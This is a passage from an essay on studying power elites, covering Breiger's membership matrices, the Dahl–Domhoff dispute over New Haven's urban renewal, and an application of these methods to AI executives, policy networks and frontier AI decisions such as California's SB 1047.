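An interlock is a tie between two organisations that share a member, director or official. *The Duality of Persons and Groups* (Breiger, 1974) shows that a single table of memberships contains both the ties between people and the ties between organisations. The people and organisations below are invented, and a 1 means that the person belongs to the organisation.

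| | Developer's board | Government advisory committee | Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Retired general | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Professor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Former senator | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To find out how many organisations two people share, multiply their rows column by column and add the results. For the professor and the former senator this gives (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2. For the investor and the professor it gives (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 0. Doing this for every pair produces a table of people by people:

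| | Investor | General | Professor | Former senator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Professor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Former senator | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The numbers on the diagonal are the memberships each person holds. The same procedure with columns instead of rows gives the interlocks. The developer and the committee share one person, the general. The committee and the foundation share two, and the developer and the foundation share nobody. If A is the membership table and Aᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, then the ties between people are

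P = AAᵀ

and the ties between organisations are

G = AᵀA

Density is the share of possible ties that exist. Here, four of the six pairs of people are tied, so the density is 67 percent. A person is central if they have many ties, and the general has the most because he shares an organisation with each of the other three. He is also the developer's only link to the rest, so if he left the committee, the developer would have no connection to the government or the foundation.

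The results depend heavily on what the researcher chooses to enter. Suppose the investor used to sit on the foundation's board and the researcher decides to count former posts. One 0 becomes a 1, the investor gains ties to the professor and the former senator, and density rises from 67 to 100 percent. Counting that one former post also makes every organisation interlock with every other.

Large gatherings cause a similar problem, because an event that everybody attends reveals very little about who is close to whom. Breiger reanalysed a 1941 study that had recorded which of 18 women in a Southern town attended each of 14 social events. Of the 153 possible pairs of women, 139 (91 percent) had been at some event together, so no groups were visible. When he dropped the four events that had guests in common with every other event, the share of connected pairs fell to 30 percent. Two cliques then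 appeared that matched the ones earlier researchers had found by hand, except that each contained one extra woman whom those researchers had considered marginal.

### Two counts of New Haven's elite

Dahl began his study of New Haven with lists like Mills's. He wanted to know whether the city's social elite and its business leaders were the same people. His social list had 231 families who had attended the local debutante ball in 1951, 1958 or 1959. His 238 economic notables were the heads of companies with the most valuable property, individual owners of large properties, people who directed several sizeable firms, and all the directors of New Haven banks. Only 24 people were on both lists, and Dahl concluded that the two groups were largely separate.

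Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, repeated the count with different definitions. He treated anyone who belonged to at least one of three social clubs as a member of the local upper class, which came to roughly 1,350 families. An earlier study of the city supported this choice, finding that club membership was the most accurate sign of a family's standing. To identify business leaders, he traced shared directors among the larger firms, added the partners of the main law firms, and left out people who lived elsewhere, which gave him 319 names. Of these, 56 percent belonged to the local upper class.

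The comparison is clearer if the definitions change one at a time:

| Business leaders | Social elite | Share of the business leaders in the social elite |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl's 238 | Families at the debutante ball | 10 percent (24 people) |
| Dahl's 238 | Members of the three clubs | 43 percent |
| Domhoff's 319 | Members of the three clubs | 56 percent |
| 139 people on both business lists | Members of the three clubs | 70 percent |
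| 91 of the 319, with two or more directorships | Members of the three clubs | 80 percent |

Most of the gap between Dahl and Domhoff comes from the social list. Using the clubs instead of the ball raises the overlap from 10 to 43 percent, even with Dahl's business list unchanged. The ball was a poor measure of the upper class. Domhoff found that almost a third of the guests in 1958 and 1959 were Yale administrators or professors, who were unlikely to be running local companies, and Dahl hadn't checked how many came from out of town.

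Domhoff's network can be criticised too. He built it outwards from the board of the First New Haven National Bank, so it leaves out firms that weren't connected. He denies that this starting point produced the result, and points out that the bank had by far the most ties, with 52 connections to 28 organisations. It is less certain how complete the network was. His main account gives 54 of the 60 large firms (90 percent), while his supplement to *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven* gives 54 of 69 (78 percent), though either would be a dense network.

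Dahl and Domhoff also disagreed about who counts as a business leader. Dahl's list included small bankers, car dealers and owners of apartment houses, many of them Jewish or Italian American, and the clubs kept most such people out. Domhoff thinks their holdings were too small for them to belong on a list of the city's economic elite. Dahl accused him of excluding Jews and Italians, and Domhoff answered that the clubs had done the excluding. But the exclusion can also support Dahl, because if people with real property in the city couldn't join its clubs, its property owners weren't a single social set.

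Even Dahl's 24 names are more than chance would produce. If the 231 had been drawn at random from New Haven's 160,000 people, on average fewer than one would have been among the 238 business leaders. The social elite was therefore heavily over-represented in business, although nine in ten business leaders weren't part of it. The figures don't show whether the well-connected directors got what they wanted from City Hall, for example over urban renewal, on which Dahl and Domhoff also disagreed.

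### A lunch at Evian

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies in Evian-les-Bains, France. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), President Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The host, President Macron, sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, a business software company. Altman also met many of the heads of state separately. Axios concluded that the companies were now the equivalent of nation-states.

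Austin Sarat, who teaches jurisprudence and political science at Amherst College, applied Mills's idea to the lunch in *AI Titans Showed Themselves to Be the World’s New “Power Elite”* (The Fulcrum, 2026). He argued that the elite Mills described as working behind the scenes was now meeting in the open, and that Mills couldn't have imagined presidents and prime ministers letting cameras show them treating executives as equals. Sarat wants writers and social movements to organise against this, as Mills hoped they would in the 1950s.

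The photograph fits Mills less well than Sarat suggests. Sarat notes that no military leaders were there, yet Mills thought the military had gained more from the new arrangement than either of the other two groups. Mills's inner core also consisted of people who had held office in one another's organisations, and attending a lunch does not give a guest a post in the host's government. The invitation also had a precedent. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts it as the second formal session between G7 leaders and private-sector representatives in the summit's 52-year history, after one with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

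The caution about Breiger's party guests applies here too. If twenty people sat at the table, the lunch would create 190 ties, one for every pair, and Altman of OpenAI and the head of a small start-up would have the same connection to Trump on the map. According to Quartz (2026), the expected guests included the chief executives of Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and the London video company Synthesia, as well as Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam AI in India. They clearly did not all have the same access to Trump as Altman.

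The guests also wanted different things. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding. That same month the Canadian government had announced a plan to help like-minded countries build an alternative to the biggest AI companies.

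The week before the summit, the Trump administration, citing an unspecified national security concern, had barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chan (2026), in the Associated Press story *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, explains that Anthropic had to take both models offline for all its customers to comply. Days later Amodei was sitting beside the president of France. Governments considered him important enough to seat there, but that hadn't protected his company from an order by one of them. The order does fit another part of Mills's argument, since it came from the executive branch and not from Congress.

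### People who cross over

A closer test of Mills's idea is to look for people who have held senior posts in more than one hierarchy. Michael Kratsios, for example, has worked in all three. He worked for the investor Peter Thiel, became chief technology officer of the United States during Trump's first term, and in 2020 also served as the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. He then went to Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and in 2025 he returned to the White House as director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy.

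Jay Clayton is closer to the lawyers and financiers whom Mills called go-betweens. In October 2026, according to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. Clayton was already director of national intelligence, and had previously been a partner in a Wall Street law firm, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairman of the investment company Apollo, and the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. None of those jobs was at an AI developer, so a map limited to AI companies and government would leave out most of his career.

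In 2025 David Sacks advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He and the firm had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency-related holdings. Mills would have thought this changed little, given his reasoning about Wilson.

Other people have moved from government to the developers. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. That June, Anthropic also named Richard Fontaine, the head of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to the trust that elects some of its directors. A map of these ties needs a date, because the people in these posts change quickly. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined OpenAI's board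 in November 2023 and resigned two years later. The boards also aren't all comparable. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, whose directors also oversee a search engine and a large advertising business.

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve to advise it on adopting new technology. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a data analysis company that sells to the military; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, who formerly led research at OpenAI. The commissions provide the kind of link to the military that was missing at Evian, but a weak one, because a part-time lieutenant colonel commands very little and Mills was writing about generals and admirals. A membership table would hide this difference, since each executive would get a 1 in the Army's column, just as a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff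 would. The commissions are better evidence that the Army wants help from these companies than that the executives have a say in military policy.

These careers show that the channels exist, but they don't show which way influence flows. A retired general on a company's board may explain the government's worries to the company, or help it win government contracts. Mills expected shared outlooks to develop in either case. A researcher could check this by comparing what someone argued before and after changing jobs.

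### Foundations that pay for policy staff

Domhoff's later work is most detailed on the "policy-planning network" of foundations, think tanks and discussion groups, which Mills largely neglected. He argues that corporate leaders finance and oversee this network, which develops broad proposals for government, while lobbyists and trade associations handle the narrower concerns of particular companies.

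AI policy has a similar network, though its largest funder doesn't fit Domhoff's description neatly. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Politico reported in 2023 that the foundation also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

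The foundation also has ties to developers. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, connects the foundation to two rival developers. He sat on OpenAI's board after the foundation granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Mills counted marriage among the strongest ties within an elite.

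But the foundation has also funded a good deal of work on the dangers of advanced AI and on rules to limit them. Many technology investors oppose such rules, so a philanthropist who made a fortune in technology doesn't necessarily share their goals.

A list of top posts also leaves out the fellows, such as a 28-year-old on a Senate committee's staff, even if they write the first draft of a bill. Hunter's account of Atlanta and the interviews by Wei and colleagues both suggest that the early drafting stage matters a great deal. Adding junior staff to the table would bring in thousands of people, most of whom have no influence. The foundation's money also reaches Congress without any shared director, so a search for interlocks would miss it. *A Brief Introduction to Network Analysis*, from Who Rules?, explains that researchers can record this kind of tie by giving it a direction and a size,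 such as the number of dollars that pass from a foundation to an organisation. Even then, the table wouldn't show whether the fellow considers the foundation's views, because the congressional office assigns the work.

The general public holds no top posts, so a researcher using the positional method can conclude that the public is powerless without examining whether officials fear it. A list of board members would not have shown that Atlanta's leaders dropped plans for fear of public resistance.

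### Do people in connected posts agree?

*Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?*, a 2025 essay in The New Republic, argues that the elite Mills described has fragmented. Much of its evidence is the decline of interlocking corporate boards. In 1974, more than 90 people each sat on five or more boards of the 500 largest American corporations, compared with 75 in 1994 and one in 2012. The essay says this inner circle once restrained the more extreme people in business. It accepted unions and some welfare spending, and in 1971 one of its organisations, the Committee for Economic Development, called for better health care and an end to poverty. Later, right-wing billionaires set up their own think tanks and campaign groups and outmanoeuvred the moderates. The essay describes those in the top posts today as less a well-organised class than a collection of Trump's followers, opportunists and people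 who look the other way.

The numbers show that one kind of tie has almost disappeared. They are weaker evidence that unity has gone too, because companies can also coordinate through trade associations, shared investors or the White House. Domhoff disputes that the elite has fractured. In a 2023 article, he and a colleague traced the directors who link foundations and think tanks to the 250 largest firms, and found that the policy-planning network still joins them. The New Republic's count would not include someone who sits on two company boards and two think-tank boards.

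The heads of AI companies both compete and cooperate. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted the same voluntary commitments in the White House Accord of September 2026. But OpenAI's president and Anthropic have given money to rival campaign funds that disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI. Mills could have accommodated both facts because he expected factions within the elite. He also wrote that people who know each other may disagree about policy and that strangers may agree. If neither friendship nor open conflict counts as evidence, only a record of what these people do when their interests are at stake can show whether they form a power elite.

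The map is no better at showing who prevails. In *Basics of Studying Power*, Domhoff accepts that people in leading positions sometimes have only formal authority, so he recommends combining this indicator with others. By June 2026, Anthropic had good connections in Washington, having hired the former director of the AI Safety Institute and chosen a think-tank president as a trustee, but it still had to switch off its best models. A map of its ties might have suggested that the company could prevent or soften such an order. To learn why it couldn't, a researcher would have to find out who asked for the order, who objected and what Anthropic tried before it complied.

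## Tracing who wins decisions: Dahl's pluralist method

Dahl thought that the answers to questions like these, about who proposed something, who objected and who got their way, were the only sound evidence of power. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* he had complained that people who believe in a hidden elite can always claim that the real rulers are one step further back. He thought the idea that "they" run things appealed to people because it is simple and dramatic, and lets them pose as insiders.

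Dahl wanted anyone who believed in a ruling elite to state the claim in a form that evidence could disprove, and he set out what that evidence would have to be. He did not say that ruling elites are impossible.

### The test for a ruling elite

Someone who believes that a ruling elite exists must first name a well-defined group. "The business community" does not qualify if the researcher decides who belongs to it after seeing who won. The researcher then collects a fair sample of important political decisions on which this group disagreed with other groups that might plausibly be in charge. If the first group's preferences regularly prevail in those cases, it is a ruling elite.

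Dahl's test counts only decisions on which people disagreed, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a chamber of commerce takes a position on twelve decisions and gets what it wants in nine, or 75 percent. Nobody else objected in seven of the twelve, on matters such as better street lighting, and the chamber won all seven. It won two of the five disputed decisions, or 40 percent. The test leaves out the seven undisputed decisions because the town would probably have had its street lights without the chamber.

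The test still leaves much to the researcher's judgement. Dahl gave no number for "regularly", and nobody has a complete list of a city's decisions to sample fairly from. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) notes that Nelson Polsby proposed criteria for choosing issues and Andrew McFarland suggested four more, but neither set a threshold separating important issues from unimportant ones. Wolfinger did not oppose the method, and had been one of Dahl's assistants in New Haven.

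He also cites a case from Seattle in which a supposed elite lost. Delbert Miller had used the reputational method there to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. According to Miller, the most important issue during his research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have stopped employers and unions from making union membership a condition of a job. Most of the people he had identified as influential favoured the law but were afraid to say so in public, and it failed. A researcher who stopped at the list of names would have missed this defeat, although one defeat doesn't prove that the businessmen usually lost.

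Dahl saw that an elite might also escape his test by shaping what other people want, since there would then be little disagreement to study. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), an article by the political scientist Peter Bachrach and the economist Morton Baratz, quotes his reply that a researcher would still need something like his test to confirm that this had happened. The reply is weak, because if a group has persuaded everyone else, there won't be any disputes for it to win.

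### Three issue areas

For *Who Governs?*, Dahl chose to study party nominations, public education and urban redevelopment. Nominations determine who can win office, and schools were the largest item in the city's budget, at a quarter to a third of spending. Redevelopment, also called urban renewal, let cities use largely federal money to buy and clear land they classed as slums, then resell it to developers, businesses and universities. It involved large sums, and business leaders could be expected to care about the result.

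Dahl and his assistants worked out who had taken part in decisions in each area and what they had done. They interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had been heavily involved, and Wolfinger spent a year at City Hall watching the mayor, Richard Lee. Dahl judged a person's influence by what he called a rough test, counting how often the person started an important policy despite opposition, vetoed a policy someone else had started, or started a policy that nobody opposed.

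In 1958 Dahl had required a ruling elite to win against opposition, but in New Haven an individual could earn credit for a policy that everybody accepted. Under the New Haven standard, the invented chamber of commerce would get credit for all nine of its successes if it had proposed them. The difference affects how to read the book's main finding about the mayor, since a long list of successful proposals may include many that the city's richest people also wanted.

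In party nominations, Dahl found that leaders inside the two parties chose the candidates for mayor without help from the social notables (people on his list of the city's high society) or the economic notables (people on his list of its business leaders). In education he examined eight decisions made between 1953 and 1959, including an eye-testing programme, measures against juvenile delinquency, new rules for promoting teachers and proposals to spend more on school libraries. In nearly all of them, the people who got their way held official positions in the school system, and the most important were Mayor Lee and the members he had appointed to the Board of Education. No economic notables and only a handful of social notables took part.

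The notables were much more active in redevelopment. According to Domhoff, who re-examined the New Haven evidence, Dahl's figures show 27 times as many notables among the participants as one would expect by chance, yet notables made up only 10 percent of the participants because they were a tiny share of the population. Someone looking for an elite would stress the first figure, but Dahl stressed the second, along with evidence that the committee on which many of the notables sat had done little. He concluded that the economic notables were "one of the many groups out of which individuals sporadically emerge" to influence city officials.

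### Dispersed inequalities

Dahl begins his explanation of these results with the city's history. Before about 1840, a tiny group of patricians had the highest social standing, the best education and the most wealth, and also held the key posts in religion, business and government. Dahl calls this pattern cumulative inequality, because anyone who was much better off in one power resource was usually better off in almost all the others.

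Industrialists broke up the pattern by taking over wealth and public office, while the patricians kept their education and social standing. Politicians from immigrant working-class families, whom Dahl calls the "ex-plebes", came next. They had little money or prestige, but their popularity with voters won them office, which gave them legal authority and the power to hand out city jobs.

In Dahl's account, New Haven had "dispersed inequalities" by the 1950s. Resources were still very unequal. The median family income in 1949 was about $2,700, while more than one family in five had less than $1,000. In one ward nearly half of the adults had attended college, and in another only one in thirty had. But a person rich in one resource was often poor in another, so no single group held all of them. A banker, for example, might have money but no following among voters.

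Domhoff's figures on club membership show that wealth, business position and social standing still went together much more often than Dahl's lists suggested. Dahl's case is stronger for popularity and elected office, which the ex-plebes had won from richer people. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether a mayor with popular support could act against the wishes of the wealthy.

### The mayor's coalition

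Dahl considered five ways in which a city's leaders might coordinate their policies. Economic notables might settle everything in private. An elected executive might hold together a "grand coalition of coalitions". A group of chieftains might bargain as near equals, much as senators do. Separate leaders might each control their own field and leave the others alone. Rivals might fight until an election, a court or a vote settled the matter.

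Dahl rejected only the first of these patterns for New Haven. Before 1953 the city had separate leaders in separate fields. A coalition of chieftains followed briefly, and then Lee, a Democrat who took office in 1954, built a coalition with an executive at its centre. The political parties were rivals throughout.

Lee's place in the coalition matters because, in Dahl's view, public office gave him influence of his own. If a mayor's authority and popularity affect decisions, voters can replace one coalition with another that has different aims, whereas an election changes very little if officials merely serve the rich. Such a coalition can also collapse when its leader can no longer reconcile the members. Dahl writes that the economic notables had failed to agree on a redevelopment programme even under a friendly Republican mayor, and that Lee had to "wheedle, cajole, recruit, organize, plan,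 negotiate, bargain, threaten" to get one.

Dahl argued against the idea that a secret group of notables ruled New Haven. None of the fifty prominent citizens had hinted at such a group, and several years of research had turned up no clue that led to one. He also pointed out that scholars and reporters had found the notables who supposedly ruled other cities in secret without much difficulty, so a group in New Haven would have had to be unusually well hidden.

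The interview files, however, contain something close to a hint. Harold Grabino, a lawyer at the city's Redevelopment Agency, told one of Dahl's assistants that the First New Haven National Bank was "at the top of the power structure" and that nothing in town got done without its support. The assistant noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter. Grabino wasn't describing a secret cabal, and he may have exaggerated, but he worked on redevelopment for the mayor's side and expressed the sort of opinion that Dahl said he had not found.

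### Who started urban renewal

Domhoff did much of his research in written records, reading the minutes of the Chamber of Commerce and the files of the planning bodies. He also interviewed participants and, with Dahl's permission, used the transcripts of Dahl's interviews. He disputes the claim that Lee had to push reluctant business leaders into action.

Much of the argument concerns Oak Street, a poor neighbourhood between Yale and the hospital. In 1943 Maurice Rotival, a visiting professor of planning at Yale commissioned by the city, suggested setting the area aside for institutions. A year later the architect Douglas Orr, whose clients included Yale and the telephone company, recommended removing all its housing and using the land for business, highways, medical offices and homes for professionals and graduate students. City officials met Yale's leaders about the site in October 1951,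 two years before Lee was elected mayor. The city needed Yale's interest because it could apply for federal help only if a private organisation was willing to buy the cleared land.

A few days after the November 1953 election, the Chamber's leaders discussed how to press the state for decisions on the highways the project needed, and worried that they would have to sell the programme to the new mayor. On 19 November five of them explained it to Lee over lunch, and he agreed with it. According to the minutes, they promised to help "get a steam shovel starting work on the redevelopment program".

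Dahl blamed the earlier delays on expense, the lack of a political process that could produce agreement, and officials who saw little to gain. Domhoff accepts the first explanation but rejects the other two. He thinks the project was waiting for Congress to change federal law (which it did in 1954), for a Connecticut court to rule on whether redevelopment was constitutional, and for the state to agree to pay for a connecting road. Lee told Dahl that redevelopment in New Haven began in February 1955, when his team took over the applications.

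Who started the project therefore depends on where the researcher begins the story:

| Starting point | Apparent initiator of the Oak Street project |
|---|---|
| 1943–44 | Rotival and Orr, the planner and the architect |
| October 1951 | The Redevelopment Agency, with Yale |
| November 1953 | The Chamber of Commerce |
| February 1955 | Mayor Lee and his staff |

Dahl knew about this problem and had illustrated it with a hypothetical company president whose every policy came from the head of the sales department. The Chamber leaders saw themselves in the sales head's role. One of them told Dahl that the Chamber had its own ten-point programme and that Lee "took the ball and has been throwing it ever since".

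The next project, a plan to rebuild the main shopping street, Church Street, with a federal grant of $13.3 million and a loan of $25.8 million, raises the same question on a larger scale. Dahl gives the credit to Edward Logue, Lee's development administrator, who drew the boundaries on a map late one night. Logue himself told Dahl that six men in the bank president's office had said they would support the plan only if the city did it "right". Grabino similarly said that the bank turned a modest scheme into a big one. The city also let the bank buy land in the project area, although the city's general policy was to lease it.

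Domhoff also questions whether Lee's skill explains why New Haven received so much federal money. By 1972 it had received $1,018 per resident, compared with $453 in Newark and $409 in Boston. Domhoff attributes the difference almost entirely to Yale, and above all to Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee who became a senator for Connecticut in 1952 and sat on the committee that oversaw the programme. Lee's staff lobbied Bush over lunch at a Yale club, and one of them told Dahl that they had needed to pressure him to get Church Street approved. Oak Street received federal approval a week before the 1955 election, which Lee won by 20,000 votes, up from about 3,500 two years earlier.

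As evidence for a statewide effect, Domhoff points out that Connecticut, excluding New Haven, received $132 per person against $110 in neighbouring Massachusetts. That is only 20 percent more, while New Haven received about two and a half times as much per resident as Boston. A senator who helped the whole state can't account for most of the gap between the two cities. Something particular to New Haven must have mattered too, perhaps Yale's connection with Bush, Lee's staff, or both.

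Domhoff's summary is that the bank and Yale "ruled" while Lee and Logue "governed", but he concedes more to Dahl than this suggests. He agrees that Lee and his aides did essential work, that the top business leaders ended up on the sidelines, and that the mayor and his appointees almost completely controlled the programme by the time Dahl began his study in 1957. He also says that the minutes don't prove that the Chamber caused the programme. They do refute the idea that the business community was passive.

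They don't settle whether the notables could have beaten Lee, because the two sides mostly wanted the same thing on redevelopment. By Dahl's 1958 standard, a decision they agreed on can't show that either side ruled. The disagreements in Domhoff's account had mixed outcomes. The bank got its land, but Yale lost its planned housing on Oak Street to a local businessman and his partners from outside the city, who had complained to federal administrators that the bidding was rigged. Lee's advisers brought labour leaders and liberals onto the Citizens Action Commission, the committee of prominent citizens that backed the programme, because they didn't want the Chamber to run it. Even so, ten of its eighteen original members belonged to the Chamber.

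The clearest losers were the small shopkeepers and poor tenants whom the projects displaced, and they lost to the mayor, the bank and Yale together.

### What the count leaves out

The choice of cases also affected the findings on schools. Most of the notables lived in the suburbs, and many of those who lived in the city sent their children to private schools. Domhoff argues that they had no reason to care about eye tests or promotion rules, so their absence from the eight decisions shows very little. Wolfinger had already partly corrected earlier critics of Dahl on this in 1971. He noted that about a third of the notables did live in New Haven, and that the economic notables had a stake in city politics wherever they lived because they controlled property there.

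The school budget would have been a better test, because property owners pay taxes. Dahl wrote that the economic notables mainly wanted to keep taxes down, and that they usually did this most effectively through the mayor and the Board of Finance. The mayor appointed the board, whose members were mostly businessmen. It recommended a tax rate that the elected aldermen could raise but not lower, and prepared budgets that they could cut but not increase. Bachrach and Baratz point out that Dahl discussed tax levels in general terms but never examined the board's decisions or how they affected the schools.

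Domhoff goes too far when he says that Lee could do nothing for the schools without business approval, since Lee chose the board's members. But a fair sample for a study of who controlled education in New Haven would have included the people who controlled its money.

Morriss (1972), in *Power in New Haven*, criticizes how Dahl counts successes and vetoes. Dahl never defines a veto. Morriss takes it to mean that one person or a minority stops a measure, and he suggests that the true counterpart of starting a policy would be starting the opposition to it. Someone who starts a successful policy may also owe the success to others. His example is Sidney Silverman, a British member of parliament whose bill to abolish hanging was about to fail when the government rearranged parliamentary business so that it could pass. Dahl's rough test would credit Silverman, although he could not have passed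 the bill alone.

Lee was in a similar position on Church Street, where the rebuilding of the centre was in danger of failing until the department store Macy's agreed to open a branch. One of his administrators later admitted that it would have been "just awful" without Macy's. Lee won the company over, but according to Wolfinger's own history of the programme, he renewed his contact with its managers through a member of Yale's governing board who was also a Macy's director. A count of successful initiatives would include Lee's win but omit the director's part in it.

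A simple count of successes also gives the eye-testing programme the same weight as the rebuilding of downtown, though the decisions differ greatly in size. Dahl had seen no satisfactory way to combine power over different matters into a single score, and adding up each person's successes raises the same problem even within one field.

Morriss's most serious complaint is that *Who Governs?* almost ignores New Haven's Black residents. Dahl mentions them as one of the groups that sometimes get their way, but Morriss cites another critic who could find no Black decision-maker in the book for the years 1950 to 1957. Disputes over school busing and the integration of housing estates came to a head in the early 1960s, soon after Dahl's research, and the city had serious riots later in the decade. "Riots are not usually part of a pluralist model", Morriss remarks. The riots are a reason to doubt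 that Dahl's three issue areas covered what mattered to all of the city's residents, though they don't prove that a business elite ruled New Haven.

The political scientist Kenneth Newton, in *A Critique of the Pluralist Model* (1969), considered Dahl's methods far better than Hunter's but thought some of their findings were much alike. He attributed part of their disagreement to what each man expected of democracy. Hunter thought Atlanta fell far short of the ideal, whereas Dahl thought New Haven was about as democratic as a reasonable person could expect and that excessive hopes would only make people cynical. Calling one city elitist and the other pluralist may therefore reflect a difference in standards.

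### Issues that nobody decides

Bachrach and Baratz's main objection was that a researcher who studies open decisions will miss nondecisions, in which issues are kept off the agenda and so are never openly decided. Dahl considered the Citizens Action Commission virtually powerless because it neither started nor vetoed proposals, though he noticed that Lee was good at guessing what it would accept. Bachrach and Baratz argued that the commission might equally have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would dislike.

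Richard Merelman replied for the pluralist side in his 1968 paper *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, calling such critics "neo-elitists" who were trying to rescue a position that others had already attacked. Nondecisions are hard to observe. If even an elite's defeats count as evidence that it kept the real issues off the agenda, the argument has the same problem as the claims about hidden rulers that Dahl criticized.

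Wolfinger added in 1971 that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done research explicitly on nondecisions, and that the necessary data were hard or impossible to get. He also complained that their later definition of a nondecision was so broad that every win by a decision-maker would count as one.

Wolfinger reports that by 1966 New Haven's renewal programme had reached $790 per resident, compared with an average of about $54 across cities, so the commission can hardly have kept Lee's plans small. But the commission's business members wanted a large programme, so the figure doesn't show what would have happened if Lee had proposed one they disliked, such as rebuilding Oak Street for the people who lived there.

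Nondecisions can leave traces, as Hunter's account of ideas that Atlanta's leaders dropped in private suggests. Researchers need minutes, letters and early drafts to find these traces, and also to study open decisions well. Menges (1968), in *Ruling Elite Theories and Research Methods*, accepted the pluralists' criticism of their rivals but thought that analyzing decisions had "intrinsic difficulties" too. Domhoff believes researchers can rarely analyze decisions this way until enough time has passed for them to read insiders' documents. Dahl's main informants were Lee and Logue, who in 1957 and 1958 were describing events several years old, and Lee still hoped to become a governor or senator. Their papers, including letters to and from Bush, became available in Yale's library only in the 1990s, some three decades after *Who Governs?* appeared.

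## Who won six decisions on frontier AI

Researchers who trace decisions on AI can't wait thirty years for the participants' private papers, but they have some advantages over Dahl. Legislatures post each version of a bill online, companies publish many of the letters they send to governors, and reporters sometimes find out within a day who drafted a document. These sources are enough to try Dahl's procedure on recent disputes.

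### Choosing the decisions

The six decisions are Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a California safety bill (September 2024); the US Senate's vote to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (July 2025); the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025); California's SB 53 (September 2025); New York's RAISE Act (December 2025); and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026). Each affected rules or formal commitments for the most capable models and ended in a recorded act such as a vote or a signature. At least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took a public position on each.

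Dahl wanted a fair sample of important decisions, and these six are not one. Five of them are American. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and including it would have raised the number of such state laws on the list from two to three. The list also omits orders to a single company, although few decisions in these years affected a developer more severely than the June 2026 order that made Anthropic switch off its best models.

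The more serious bias is towards issues that reached a decision. In 2023 OpenAI openly called for governments to license powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and the idea then dropped out of serious discussion in Washington for about three years without being voted down. Bills can also stall late in the process. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026. These delays benefited anyone content with having no federal law, but the six decisions don't include them.

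### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit that had received grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

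OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote letters against the bill. OpenAI's main argument was that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI, campaigned against the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, who represents San Francisco.

Anthropic bargained instead, sending legislators a list of proposed changes in July 2024. It wanted California to hold developers responsible after a catastrophe rather than police their safety plans in advance, and it objected to a new state agency for frontier models. In August the legislators dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta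 still opposed it.

Both houses passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The opponents got the result they wanted, but it is harder to show that they caused it. In his veto message, Newsom accepted that California might need to act on its own if Congress did not, which contradicts OpenAI's main argument. He also had the state's economy to consider, and a party elder opposed the bill. To measure the companies' influence in Dahl's sense, a researcher would need to know how likely a veto was without their letters, which nobody knows.

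### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

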